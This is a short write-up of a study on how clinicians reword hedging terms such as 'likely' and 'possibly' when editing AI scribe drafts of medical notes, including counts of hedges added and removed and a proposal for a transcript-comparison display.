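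In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied what clinicians do with hedging terms when they correct an AI draft. They compared drafts from two commercial AI scribes with the final notes at University of California Health, covering 62,811 note sections. They searched for 536 hedging terms and focused on passages that clinicians had reworded, excluding sentences deleted or added in full.

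The reworded passages contained a hedge only after editing in 4,803 sections and only before editing in 3,135. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly", which happened 71 times. Zhou and colleagues also scored each term by whether it made a statement more or less certain. By that score, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain.

The shift towards doubt may be smaller than it looks from these numbers, because the clinicians also made the passages longer. The reworded text grew from an average of 3.8 to 5.45 words per section. The total number of hedges rose from 6,990 to 10,381, but the rate rose only from 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The list of terms also includes words such as "or" and "if", which often express no doubt about a diagnosis. However, the score has only three values, so changing "likely" to "possibly" probably counts as no change, even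 though it weakens the statement.

The edits show that clinicians change individual words to express more or less doubt, even without highlighting to prompt them. Some edits restore doubt that the draft lost. Others may add doubt that the clinician never spoke aloud, which a comparison with the transcript could not have revealed. Clinicians in an earlier study also described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection, so an added hedge doesn't always mean the draft was wrong.

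Token probabilities would be a poor guide to these edits, since a model can assign a probability near 1 to a word that overstates a diagnosis. A display could instead compare the draft with the transcript and show the corresponding phrases side by side. The clinician might then weigh a spoken "could be" against a written "likely", a kind of judgement clinicians already make in these edits.
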